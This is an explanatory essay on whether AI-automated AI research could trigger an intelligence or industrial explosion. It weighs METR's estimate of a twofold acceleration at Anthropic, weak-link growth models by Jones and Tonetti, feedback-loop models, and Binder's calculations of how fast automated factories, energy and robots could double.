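The acceleration is still larger than many specialists expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If compute growth supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as Forethought assumed for the industry, and has continued at the same pace, software must now contribute about 2.8 times as much as before.

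METR's result doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues' condition is about what would happen if staff and compute stopped growing, but Anthropic's were still growing. The pace can also double once when feedback is too weak to double it again. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about these limits several times during the investigation and was not confident in its conclusion.

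The staff's own estimates were much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort really doubled between those two models, the feedback would be above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold as long as the models are less than 4.5 ECI points apart, or less than 1.5 points if labour has a weight of only a third.

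A twelvefold gain in productivity is hard to reconcile with a pace that has only doubled. Either the staff greatly overestimate the gain, or a shortage of something else, such as experimental compute, holds back the company as a whole. METR's July estimate would put the gain at about 3.5-fold. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

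### What outsiders can check

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

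Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. Given the uncertainty in all these estimates, the difference between "not yet double" and "about double" is mostly one of presentation, but it could affect how Anthropic applies its own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

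The companies' figures for automation are self-reported too. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from that trend that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI's data on research tasks show more limited automation. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

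Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Extensive assistance can double the pace of progress without removing people from the work.

### Are ideas getting harder to find too quickly?

In a September 2026 essay on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, the writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Naam thinks that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each increase in capability speeds up research less than the one before, and that faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

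METR's report has weakened that last point, at least for Anthropic. The unreleased models make it harder to argue that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump at Mythos, although, as Mowshowitz points out, that was a reasonable conclusion from the released models alone. Naam's point about short pieces of research holds up better, because OpenAI's data and METR's interviews suggest that people remain closely involved.

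Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because any finite *r* already allows for ideas getting harder to find.

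Costs would also rise if the feedback were near the threshold. If *r* is 1, each gain of 4.5 ECI points from better algorithms takes twice as much research as the one before, even though the feedback is just strong enough to sustain itself. Garicano and Imas's evidence would count strongly against an explosion only if costs were rising faster than AI could expand the research workforce.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to greatly expand AI research. He compares the field to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems within about three years. In both fields, he argues, systems can check their answers, practise thousands of times and combine ideas from neighbouring areas. AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and doesn't stop at night or at weekends, so he estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times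 as much work per week. Automated engineers could also build tens of thousands of times as many practice environments, where AI systems learn by trial and error. Those environments could matter more than any new algorithm if, as some researchers believe, most algorithmic progress really comes from better training data.

But checking an answer in AI research often takes much more compute than in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof with little compute, while testing a new training method may require training a model. If AI increased research labour 50-fold while experimental compute stayed fixed, and labour had a weight of one-third, the speedup would depend on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Research would go about 3.7 times as fast with an elasticity of 1, but only about 1.5 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5. Whitfill and Wu's data don't establish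 which elasticity is correct.

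## Why tasks that machines cannot do limit growth

If the economy still depends on work that AI can't do, AI could improve a thousandfold while output rises by only a fifth. The increase depends on how easily plentiful work of one kind can make up for scarce work of another. AI companies face the same problem when their research labour multiplies but their computing power for experiments does not.

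### Output when tasks complement each other

Two tasks are complements if the economy needs both and more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A builder who gets architectural drawings instantly and for free still needs someone to lay the bricks.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treated AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over a growing share of the tasks that produce goods and ideas. Tasks that are essential but hard to improve then limit how fast the economy can grow, however good machines become at everything else. They also found that growth could become explosive if machines did every task in production and research.

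Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the essential tasks that hold output back "weak links". They work out what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)),

where *s* is the share of total costs that currently goes to those tasks, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

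If *σ* is one-half, the exponent is 1. If productivity then becomes infinite at tasks that make up half of all costs, output doubles once. At 90%, output rises tenfold, and at 95%, twentyfold. The same arithmetic applies to a job whose steps are done one after another. If the steps that took half of the hours now take no time, a worker can finish twice as many jobs in a day, but no further improvement in those steps will help. Most of the gain comes well before productivity is infinite, as in the earlier example of a tenfold increase in research labour.

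The table shows how much output is multiplied at different elasticities.

| Share of costs at which AI is infinitely productive | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The 33% row is Jones and Tonetti's example of automating cognitive work. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that half of this pays for work someone could do remotely on a computer. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth, and AI would need to be infinitely productive at 80% of all tasks for output to double.

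The choice of 0.3 has some support. A review of many studies put the average elasticity between capital and labour at about that level, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for *σ*. When labour becomes scarce, firms can give some of its tasks to machines, so capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves. Spending on computers also supports a low value. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing easily replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper.

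But the formula leaves out a large source of gains because it assumes that people do no other work once AI takes over their tasks. Suppose people do all the work in an economy and *σ* is one-half. If AI takes over half of the tasks and everyone moves to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and output quadruples instead of doubling. In the cognitive example with *σ* at 0.3, moving the displaced workers into physical jobs would raise the gain from 19% to about 48%, if they did those jobs as well as current workers and the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same. Retraining accountants as electricians takes longer than a few months, so the lower figures are a better guide to a sudden change.

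### A surge that stops

The limits in the table restrict how far output can rise, but not how fast. At an elasticity of one-half, if AI became extremely productive at half of all tasks within three months, output would double in that time and growth would then fall back.

A longer surge can look just like an explosion, for example if AI takes over 95% of tasks at an even pace over a year and is almost infinitely productive at each one, with *σ* still at one-half.

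| Months since the start | Share of tasks automated | Output (start = 1) | Time since the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 50% | 2 | 6.3 months |
| 9.5 | 75% | 4 | 3.2 months |
| 11.1 | 87.5% | 8 | 1.6 months |
| 11.8 | 93.75% | 16 | 3½ weeks |
| 12 | 95% | 20 | no further doubling |

Each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before, even though AI doesn't take over tasks any faster as the year goes on. Output stops at twenty times its starting level, although a forecaster who extended the curve in the last week of the year would expect it to become infinite within four weeks. With *σ* at 0.3, output takes ten months to double and never doubles again.

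So output could still double within months despite weak links, but continued improvement in AI would not be enough to keep it doubling. The example also assumes that firms can use the AI as soon as it is capable, and that there are enough chips to run it.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti expect automation to spread more gradually, based on how it spread in the past. They used ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in several American industries and in private business as a whole, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one by a given year. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

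In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Each improvement matters less over time unless machines also move into new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped spreading in 1950, private business would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth through 2023. Automation therefore had to keep spreading just to hold growth at its usual rate.

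They call the ChatGPT measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. If the true pace of automation was half the pace measured with ChatGPT, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

For the future, they add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. They simulate two versions:

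- Machines keep improving as they have across private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration.
- Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is nearly 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

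If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth in both versions eventually falls to the rate at which people get better, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the slower version, however, nobody could tell from the next 75 years of growth figures whether machines would ever be able to do every task.

The versions differ because *Φ*, which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself, is about 2.06 in the faster one and 0.95 in the slower one. Growth explodes if *Φ* is above 1. If *Φ* is below 1 and the population grows at 1% a year, growth in income per person approaches *Φ* ÷ (1 − *Φ*) per cent a year. With *Φ* at 0.95, that is 19% a year, which doubles income per person about every four years, although growth would take far more than 50 years to reach that rate. With *Φ* at 0.9, growth approaches only 9% a year.

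Jones and Tonetti explain the faster version with a simpler equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power *Φ* − 1. Under this equation, growth would pass 30% a year about three and a half years before output became infinite. Output would be doubling every year about 16 months before that point, and every three months only in the last four months. If the full simulation behaves similarly, a doubling within months would come only after several years of visibly extraordinary growth, and only if physical production could keep up.

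The dates are not very reliable. The faster version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, which did not happen in the real economy, so the 40 years before growth explodes are more informative than the date of the explosion. The paper is also preliminary, and its results have changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports from an earlier version that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) gives 2040 growth in the fastest scenario as 13%, instead of nearly 10%.

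Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, because automation would come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. The timing of automation seems to be the main point of disagreement. In their faster version, machines initially automate 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. Someone who thinks AI will outperform people at most cognitive work within a few years expects a much higher rate. The simulations assume that AI will resemble past computers, so they give that person little reason to change their mind unless that assumption is right.

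Jones defends the comparison in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) by pointing out that we each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from the essay that the effect on total growth will be modest for a decade or two. The history of computers supports that view as long as AI leaves decisions such as the choice of matrix to people. If AI also made those decisions, it would remove the limit on which the comparison rests.

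### Feedback across research and the economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth could be much faster in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research. They model research as a network of sectors and find that automating it can activate two feedback loops that strengthen each other. In the first, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

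Sectors that improve each other can accelerate together even if none could alone. As a simplified example, suppose a 1% improvement in software raises yearly progress by 0.7% in software and 0.4% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips raises it by 0.7% in chips and 0.4% in software. For the percentage growth rate to rise, yearly progress has to increase by more than the 1% by which the technology itself has improved. Neither sector could manage this alone, at 0.7%. But if both improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. With more sectors, the strengths of these links form a matrix, and growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies an improvement, is above 1.

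Cunningham and colleagues use this framework to add economic feedback to their model of AI research. They roughly estimate that the feedback within AI research is about 0.6 of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Economic feedback could supply the missing 0.4 if, for instance, a 1% increase in the computing power and data used for training raised world output by 0.4%, and spending on both rose in proportion to output. AI is currently far too small a part of the economy to have an effect that large. A similar loop already operates within individual companies, whose better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower than those within research.

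Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Output starts doubling in months or weeks only at the end of that period, so the result doesn't imply that output would double within months of AI taking over software research.

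The six-year figure also depends on the initial growth rate. In the one-variable equation from the previous section, the time to infinity is 1 ÷ ((feedback strength − 1) × initial growth rate). A technology that already triples every year, as AI algorithms may do, needs a feedback strength of only 1.15 to reach infinity in six years. An economy growing at 3% a year would need more than two centuries at the same strength, and 34 years at a strength of 2. So even if the condition for explosive growth already holds, output can take decades to rise noticeably when the feedback strength is close to the threshold. A very fast explosion requires the pace of AI research to carry over to the rest of the economy, which weak links might prevent.

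### How fast automation would have to spread

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations give an idea of how fast that is for output. When the share of income that goes to capital is stable,

growth of output per person = automation rate ÷ (1 − *σ*) + improvement in people's own productivity.

The automation rate is the share of the tasks still done by people that machines take over in a year. Dividing by 1 − *σ* accounts for the benefit of concentrating people on fewer tasks. If *σ* is 0.3 and people don't get better at their work, output doubles each time machines take over about 38% of the tasks still left to people.

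| Output per person doubles every | Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year |
|---|---|
| 2.6 years | 17% |
| 1 year | 38% |
| 3 months | 86% |
| 1 month | 99.7% |

In Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, the rate at which machines take over tasks starts at 1.7% a year in one and 4% in the other. For the economy to double every three months, machines would have to take over in one year the tasks that would take them about half a century at the 4% rate.

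Some measurements of AI suggest such rates are possible, at least in software. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of METR's time horizon, which recently took 131 days, automates about 60% of the work that AI researchers still have to do. If machines took over the whole economy's tasks at that pace, output would double about every ten weeks, according to the equation. But the estimate comes from short, well-specified tests, mostly of programming, and almost nobody thinks jobs in hospitals or on building sites are becoming automatable at the same rate. The equation also assumes there is enough capital to do each newly automated task, which for physical work means robots as well as software.

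### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Most models of the software feedback loop represent AI capability as a single quantity that raises both research speed and economic output. Cunningham and colleagues instead distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop, so AI research could speed up without limit with little effect on economic output.

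Output can also accelerate only if the gains in broad capabilities from better algorithms don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises output by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. Output would then rise by at most about 21% in total, no matter how many doublings follow or how quickly they come.

Cunningham and colleagues think this pattern is possible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while practical skills may require data that nobody has collected. They acknowledge that a clean division is too simple. AI progress might accelerate wherever answers are easy to check, which includes AI research and much of mathematics and programming. That would affect the real economy, but very unevenly, and AI's skills could eventually extend to work where results are harder to judge.

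Robin Hanson makes a stronger version of the argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He writes that a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics and tried to live by selling mathematical advice would stay poor, because the world needs little such advice and mathematical skill helps too little in other professions. He thinks AI companies may be in a similar position. He doubts that METR's finding of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic reflects a lasting speed-up. Even if it does, and AI rapidly improves itself at mathematics and coding, he expects AI to take decades to spread through most of the economy.

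Hanson's view rests on the idea that intelligence consists of a large library of particular skills rather than a few general ways of learning. People who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things easily. Hanson attributes this to better brains, which apply the same inherited library faster and more reliably, rather than to general tricks learned from mathematics. If he is right, training an AI to excel at mathematics would not make it much faster at learning to run a warehouse.

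That explanation allows a counterargument. If better hardware makes a person quicker at learning everything, better learning algorithms might do the same for an AI, and AI researchers try to find such algorithms. An AI that was good only at AI research could then still produce successors that learned a wide range of jobs, provided they had enough data or practice. Whether they would is an empirical question, and skill at mathematics is weak evidence either way.

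Hanson also argues that if AI had made programmers much more productive, their total pay should have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. But total pay would rise only if demand for software grew faster than its cost fell. When a task that complements others becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as they have with computers. Flat total pay could therefore accompany a large gain in productivity. A reader replied on the blog that it is too early to expect an effect, because most companies have not been through a single annual pay review since coding agents became clearly useful.

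### Which tasks would remain

Hanson's argument is against the premise that AI will surpass people at most cognitive work, not against what would follow if it did. A forecast that starts with AI superior in most domains already assumes that AI is broadly capable, so anyone who accepts that starting point can't reject the conclusion on the grounds that AI is too narrow.

Even a broad AI might leave some tasks undone, and those tasks take up a larger share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. For example, if AI becomes ten times as productive at tasks that make up 90% of costs, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (*σ*) is one-half, the remaining tasks grow from 10% of spending to about 26%.

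Jones and Tonetti suggest some tasks that people will probably keep for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. These would not all limit growth in the same way. People may always prefer to watch human athletes, but the production of other goods does not depend on sport. If the only tasks left to people were those that customers preferred a human to do, the output of other goods could keep doubling while people spent a growing share of their income on services from one another. Production can depend on negotiation, though the obstacle to automating it may be the law or a lack of trust rather than the AI's ability.

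Firms can also work around a weak link. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a task such as tilling the soil stays the same for centuries while people invent new procedures for it, from hand tools to the ox-drawn plough to the satellite-guided tractor. A robot that can't rewire an old house might still assemble a new one with the wiring already in its walls. Over decades, such changes make tasks more replaceable than current estimates of *σ* suggest. Over a few months, most firms would have to use the buildings, equipment and procedures they already have, so weak links would restrict a sudden boom much more than a gradual one.

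Electrical wiring and much of caring for people require physical work as well as judgement. Even an AI that knew exactly what to do could take over these tasks only as fast as factories could build robots to do them.

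## How fast factories, energy and robots could double

Factories need steel, electricity and other machines before they can build robots. With today's production methods, a fully automated industry could double its output about once a year, but the first doubling would take several years. Doubling every few months would require lighter equipment and much faster construction, and doubling every few weeks would require an industry unlike any that exists.

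### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought use "industrial explosion" to mean accelerating growth in physical production once robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. They expect it to start after an intelligence explosion and to be slower. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to do so. Building robots also takes longer than copying software.

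| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | People following instructions from AI | Output rises about tenfold within a few years |
| Automated factories | Robots and other machines | Output doubles about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that build larger ones | Output doubles in days or weeks |

The evidence gets weaker with each stage. The first estimate relies on differences between existing workers and firms, the second on machines that exist but still need people, and the third on living organisms.

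The tenfold figure assumes twice as many manual workers, each producing five times as much. The number of workers might double as people who lost desk jobs took up physical work. Davidson and Hadshar think the best manual workers produce two to six times as much as average ones at similar tasks, and that AI could bring most people close to the best by telling them what to do. It could also make badly run firms more like well-run ones.

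Readers disputed several of these factors. David Manheim thought the estimate might be too low, because the best workers may be far better than a bell curve implies. Benjamin Todd replied that most studies find a bell curve outside elite knowledge work. Another reader doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, since many former office workers might prefer to live on benefits.

Data on whole factories suggest a smaller gain. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, cites US statistics showing that a plant more productive than 90% of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one. He credits AI with closing only a third of that gap, because much of the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. These figures count machinery and materials as well as labour, so they don't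 directly contradict the estimate for individual workers. But someone who lays bricks five times as fast needs five times as many bricks, so materials and energy could hold back a tenfold rise even if AI made every worker excellent.

A tenfold rise would mean a doubling about every 11 months if it took three years, or every 18 months if it took five. Either way, the rise would end after a little more than three doublings, when people could not work any more efficiently.

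### The fastest an economy can copy itself

Once machines do all the work, growth depends on how quickly factories and equipment can produce more of themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest growth an economy can sustain if it reinvests everything it produces. This von Neumann growth rate extends the payback formula for a single kind of machine to many industries that supply each other.

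Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel. In a year, one machine can either build two new machines, each from 10 tonnes of steel, or make 20 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If 50 of 100 machines build machines and the other 50 make steel, the economy produces 100 new machines a year and exactly the 1,000 tonnes of steel they require. Ten machines wear out each year, so the total grows by 90. At that growth rate of 0.9 a year, compounded continuously, the economy doubles about every nine months. No other split gives faster growth, because steel would run short if more machines built machines and pile up if fewer did.

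Speeding up only one industry has a limited effect on growth. If machine-building becomes twice as fast but steelmaking doesn't, growth is fastest when a third of the machines build other machines. The growth rate then rises from 0.9 to only 1.23, and the doubling time falls to just under seven months. If steelmaking instead becomes four times slower, the growth rate drops to 0.3 and doubling takes 2.3 years.

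### Binder's calculation for the United States

Binder did the same calculation for 398 industries in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. His main source is the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from the others, such as how many dollars of steel go into each dollar's worth of cars. Other official tables show what buildings and equipment each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and structures 2% to 4%. He added roads, water systems and publicly owned power utilities, which raised the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

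The growth rate *g* comes from the equation

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*,

where *x* lists the output of every industry. The matrix *A* gives the materials and services that each industry uses up, *D* gives what it needs to replace worn-out capital, and *B* gives the capital it must have for each dollar of yearly output. The equation says that all output goes to one of three uses: running the economy, repairing it or enlarging it. Consumption is zero. Only one value of *g* works with positive output in every industry, and that is the von Neumann growth rate.

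The result depends on how many hours a week the equipment runs. Most plants stand idle for part of the week, so Binder used surveys of American factories to calculate four cases. In the first, plants run as they do now. In the second, they run at full capacity within existing shifts. In the third, they are staffed around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with realistic pauses for maintenance. In the fourth, they run without pauses, which is a theoretical maximum.

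He also included the cost of the robots and AI servers that would replace human workers. In his central estimate, a $30,000 robot working almost continuously replaces about four people, and a server with eight AI chips replaces more than a hundred, assuming AI needs about as much computation as a human brain.

The table gives growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets. Each row includes the adjustments in the rows above it. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.61 means growth of 84% over a year.

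| | Present use of equipment | Full capacity in existing shifts | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing paid for | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.64 (13 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
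| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.55 (15 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.30 (28 months) | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could maintain equipment faster than people, but furnaces would still have to cool and tools would still wear out. Even in the most extreme case, with free labour, no delays and no consumption, output takes six months to double, so automation alone can't double output every three months with 2017 production methods.

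Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an economy that reinvests half of its output would double every 20 months. He thinks competition between countries and companies would push the reinvested share higher, since those that invest less would soon fall behind.

The American figures don't seem unusual. In coarser data for 18 rich countries, most doubling times range from one year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany, before accounting for robots or delays. Doubling times for Ireland and the United Kingdom are shorter, but Binder attributes this to flaws in the data.

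All these rates measure physical output, not gross world product. Binder doesn't convert them to gross world product because the prices used to add up different goods would change drastically. The fastest-growing economy in his model also differs greatly from today's. Machinery makes up 17% of its output, compared with 1% of American output today, and construction makes up almost 20%, compared with 5%. It includes no restaurants or hospitals. Steel and machinery output could therefore double every year for some time before noticeably changing the growth rate of gross world product.

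### Doubts about the robots

Humanoid robots currently cost a few hundred thousand dollars because companies build them in small numbers with much custom engineering. Binder's $30,000 price is based on mass production similar to that of cars, which use many of the same materials. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time with present use of equipment rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. The effect is moderate because most of the capital in the model consists of ordinary buildings and machinery.

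Some errors of this kind would overturn the result. Replying to readers as djbinder, he agreed that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expected them to fall quickly. He also doubted that chip production would be a bottleneck, because chip factories make up a small share of the capital required, but said he had not investigated this in detail. His tables would not show such a bottleneck if chipmaking were only a small part of a broader industry.

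A robot's price matters much less than whether it can do the job. A spot-welding robot in a car factory repeats a movement that an engineer programmed, while a robot that repairs other robots has to deal with faults nobody foresaw. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control machinery. People have used remote manipulators for decades to handle radioactive material and perform surgery, which shows that hardware can do skilled work when it is controlled well. This makes it reasonable to expect robots to become capable soon after AI does, but less reasonable to expect them to be reliable enough to run a whole supply chain unattended, where a single part that nobody can repair may stop a factory.

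Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is, according to the person who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. That seems right, since the model starts from the assumption that AI has automated everything.

Past growth of capital has been much slower. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* uses the benchmark of South Korea, whose stock of physical capital once grew by about 13% a year, doubling in five and a half years. It describes a tenfold increase in ten years as infeasible with today's technology, but notes that economic theory sets no limit on how productive new capital goods can become. Binder reaches a faster figure probably because his "existing methods" include a robot workforce that doesn't exist yet.

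### The first doubling takes longest

Binder's growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories, so its mix would have to change before it could grow at those rates.

In the earlier example, suppose 80 of the 100 machines make consumer goods, and society wants to keep that output constant. The other 20 make machines and steel. They produce 20 machines a year, but 10 of those replace worn-out ones, so the total initially grows by 10% a year instead of 90%. If all additional machines go into making machines and steel, the total takes about two years and seven months to double. The next doubling takes 14 months and the one after that takes 11, as the doubling time approaches its nine-month limit.

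In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder simulates this change with 71 industries. Consumption stays at its present level, and a planner decides which industries to expand. In the simulation, production of machinery and basic metals doubles within months because these industries start small. Construction takes longer, and electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large part of the economy and expensive to expand.

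Since everything uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single indicator of the economy's size. Utilities first double after 4.3 years if equipment is used as much as it is now, or after 2.4 years if plants run around the clock. These figures assume that new equipment starts work as soon as someone pays for it. If plants run around the clock, half of output is reinvested and equipment starts work an average of six months after payment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

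Several obvious ways to speed this up achieve little:

- Saving more than about 70% of output has almost no effect, because the limit is how fast the machinery and construction industries can expand.
- Converting or scrapping existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, since much of it is housing or still in use.
- Cheaper robots have only a minor effect, while running equipment for longer hours shortens the wait considerably.

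The simulation makes some generous assumptions, such as a planner who makes no mistakes and industries fully automated from the first day. It might also be too pessimistic, since firms would probably have automated a good deal before AI could do everything. But even in its best case, energy production takes more than two years to double. The simulation also casts doubt on Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, in which physical output rises tenfold within a few years while people still do the work. Even without construction delays, the automated economy needs 4.9 years to increase utilities eightfold, so that tenfold rise would have to use much less energy per unit of output.

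### Getting from a year to a few months

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asked how fast an automated economy could grow if it used existing or older methods but chose them for speed. He considered four changes to current practice:

- **Removing what only people need.** An automated mine doesn't need offices, lunches, payroll staff or vehicles with driver's cabs. Binder is most confident about this change, which together with compressed construction times gives a doubling about every nine and a half months.
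- **Running every plant well.** AI could close part of the gap between average and leading factories.
- **Building equipment that doesn't last.** A machine that works for 30 years is a good investment when growth is slow. If the economy doubles every year, it will be about a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out, so almost all of the machine's output comes when it hardly matters. A cheaper machine with a shorter life would allow faster growth.
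- **Using more labour and less equipment.** Factories use expensive machinery partly to save on wages. When robots cost 8% as much as human workers, it pays to use more of them and less of everything else.

All four changes together cut the doubling time to about six months. Binder also let the model use any of the production methods in American tables going back to 1947, when factories used more workers and less equipment. The economy's capacity to copy itself has more than halved since then, because firms replaced workers with machines. Combining the old methods with the first three changes gives doubling times of about four and a half to five months.

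Binder's central range for the doubling time is four to eight months, and he thinks existing methods can't go much faster. These are maximum rates for an economy that has finished rebuilding its mix of industries and consumes nothing. The individual effects are also uncertain. For instance, the estimate for using more labour extrapolates from small past wage changes to a wage fall of more than 90%, and Binder warns against taking it too seriously.

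Construction delays would be a serious obstacle to going beyond this, because they do more harm the faster an economy grows. If an economy doubles every three months, it becomes four times as large during a six-month delay, and equipment has to repay its cost in about one month instead of the four it would have without the delay. If the economy doubles every month, it becomes 64 times as large in that time, and equipment has to repay its cost in about 16 hours instead of six weeks. Making equipment more productive can't easily compensate for that, so for the economy to double in weeks, builders would have to finish factories in weeks too.

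Large factories usually take one or two years to build. Tesla completed its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish comparable projects in three to six months. The average delay between installing materials and opening the factory is about half the construction time, because builders install some materials only near the end. Concrete still needs time to harden, and a new chip factory needs time to reduce its share of faulty chips.

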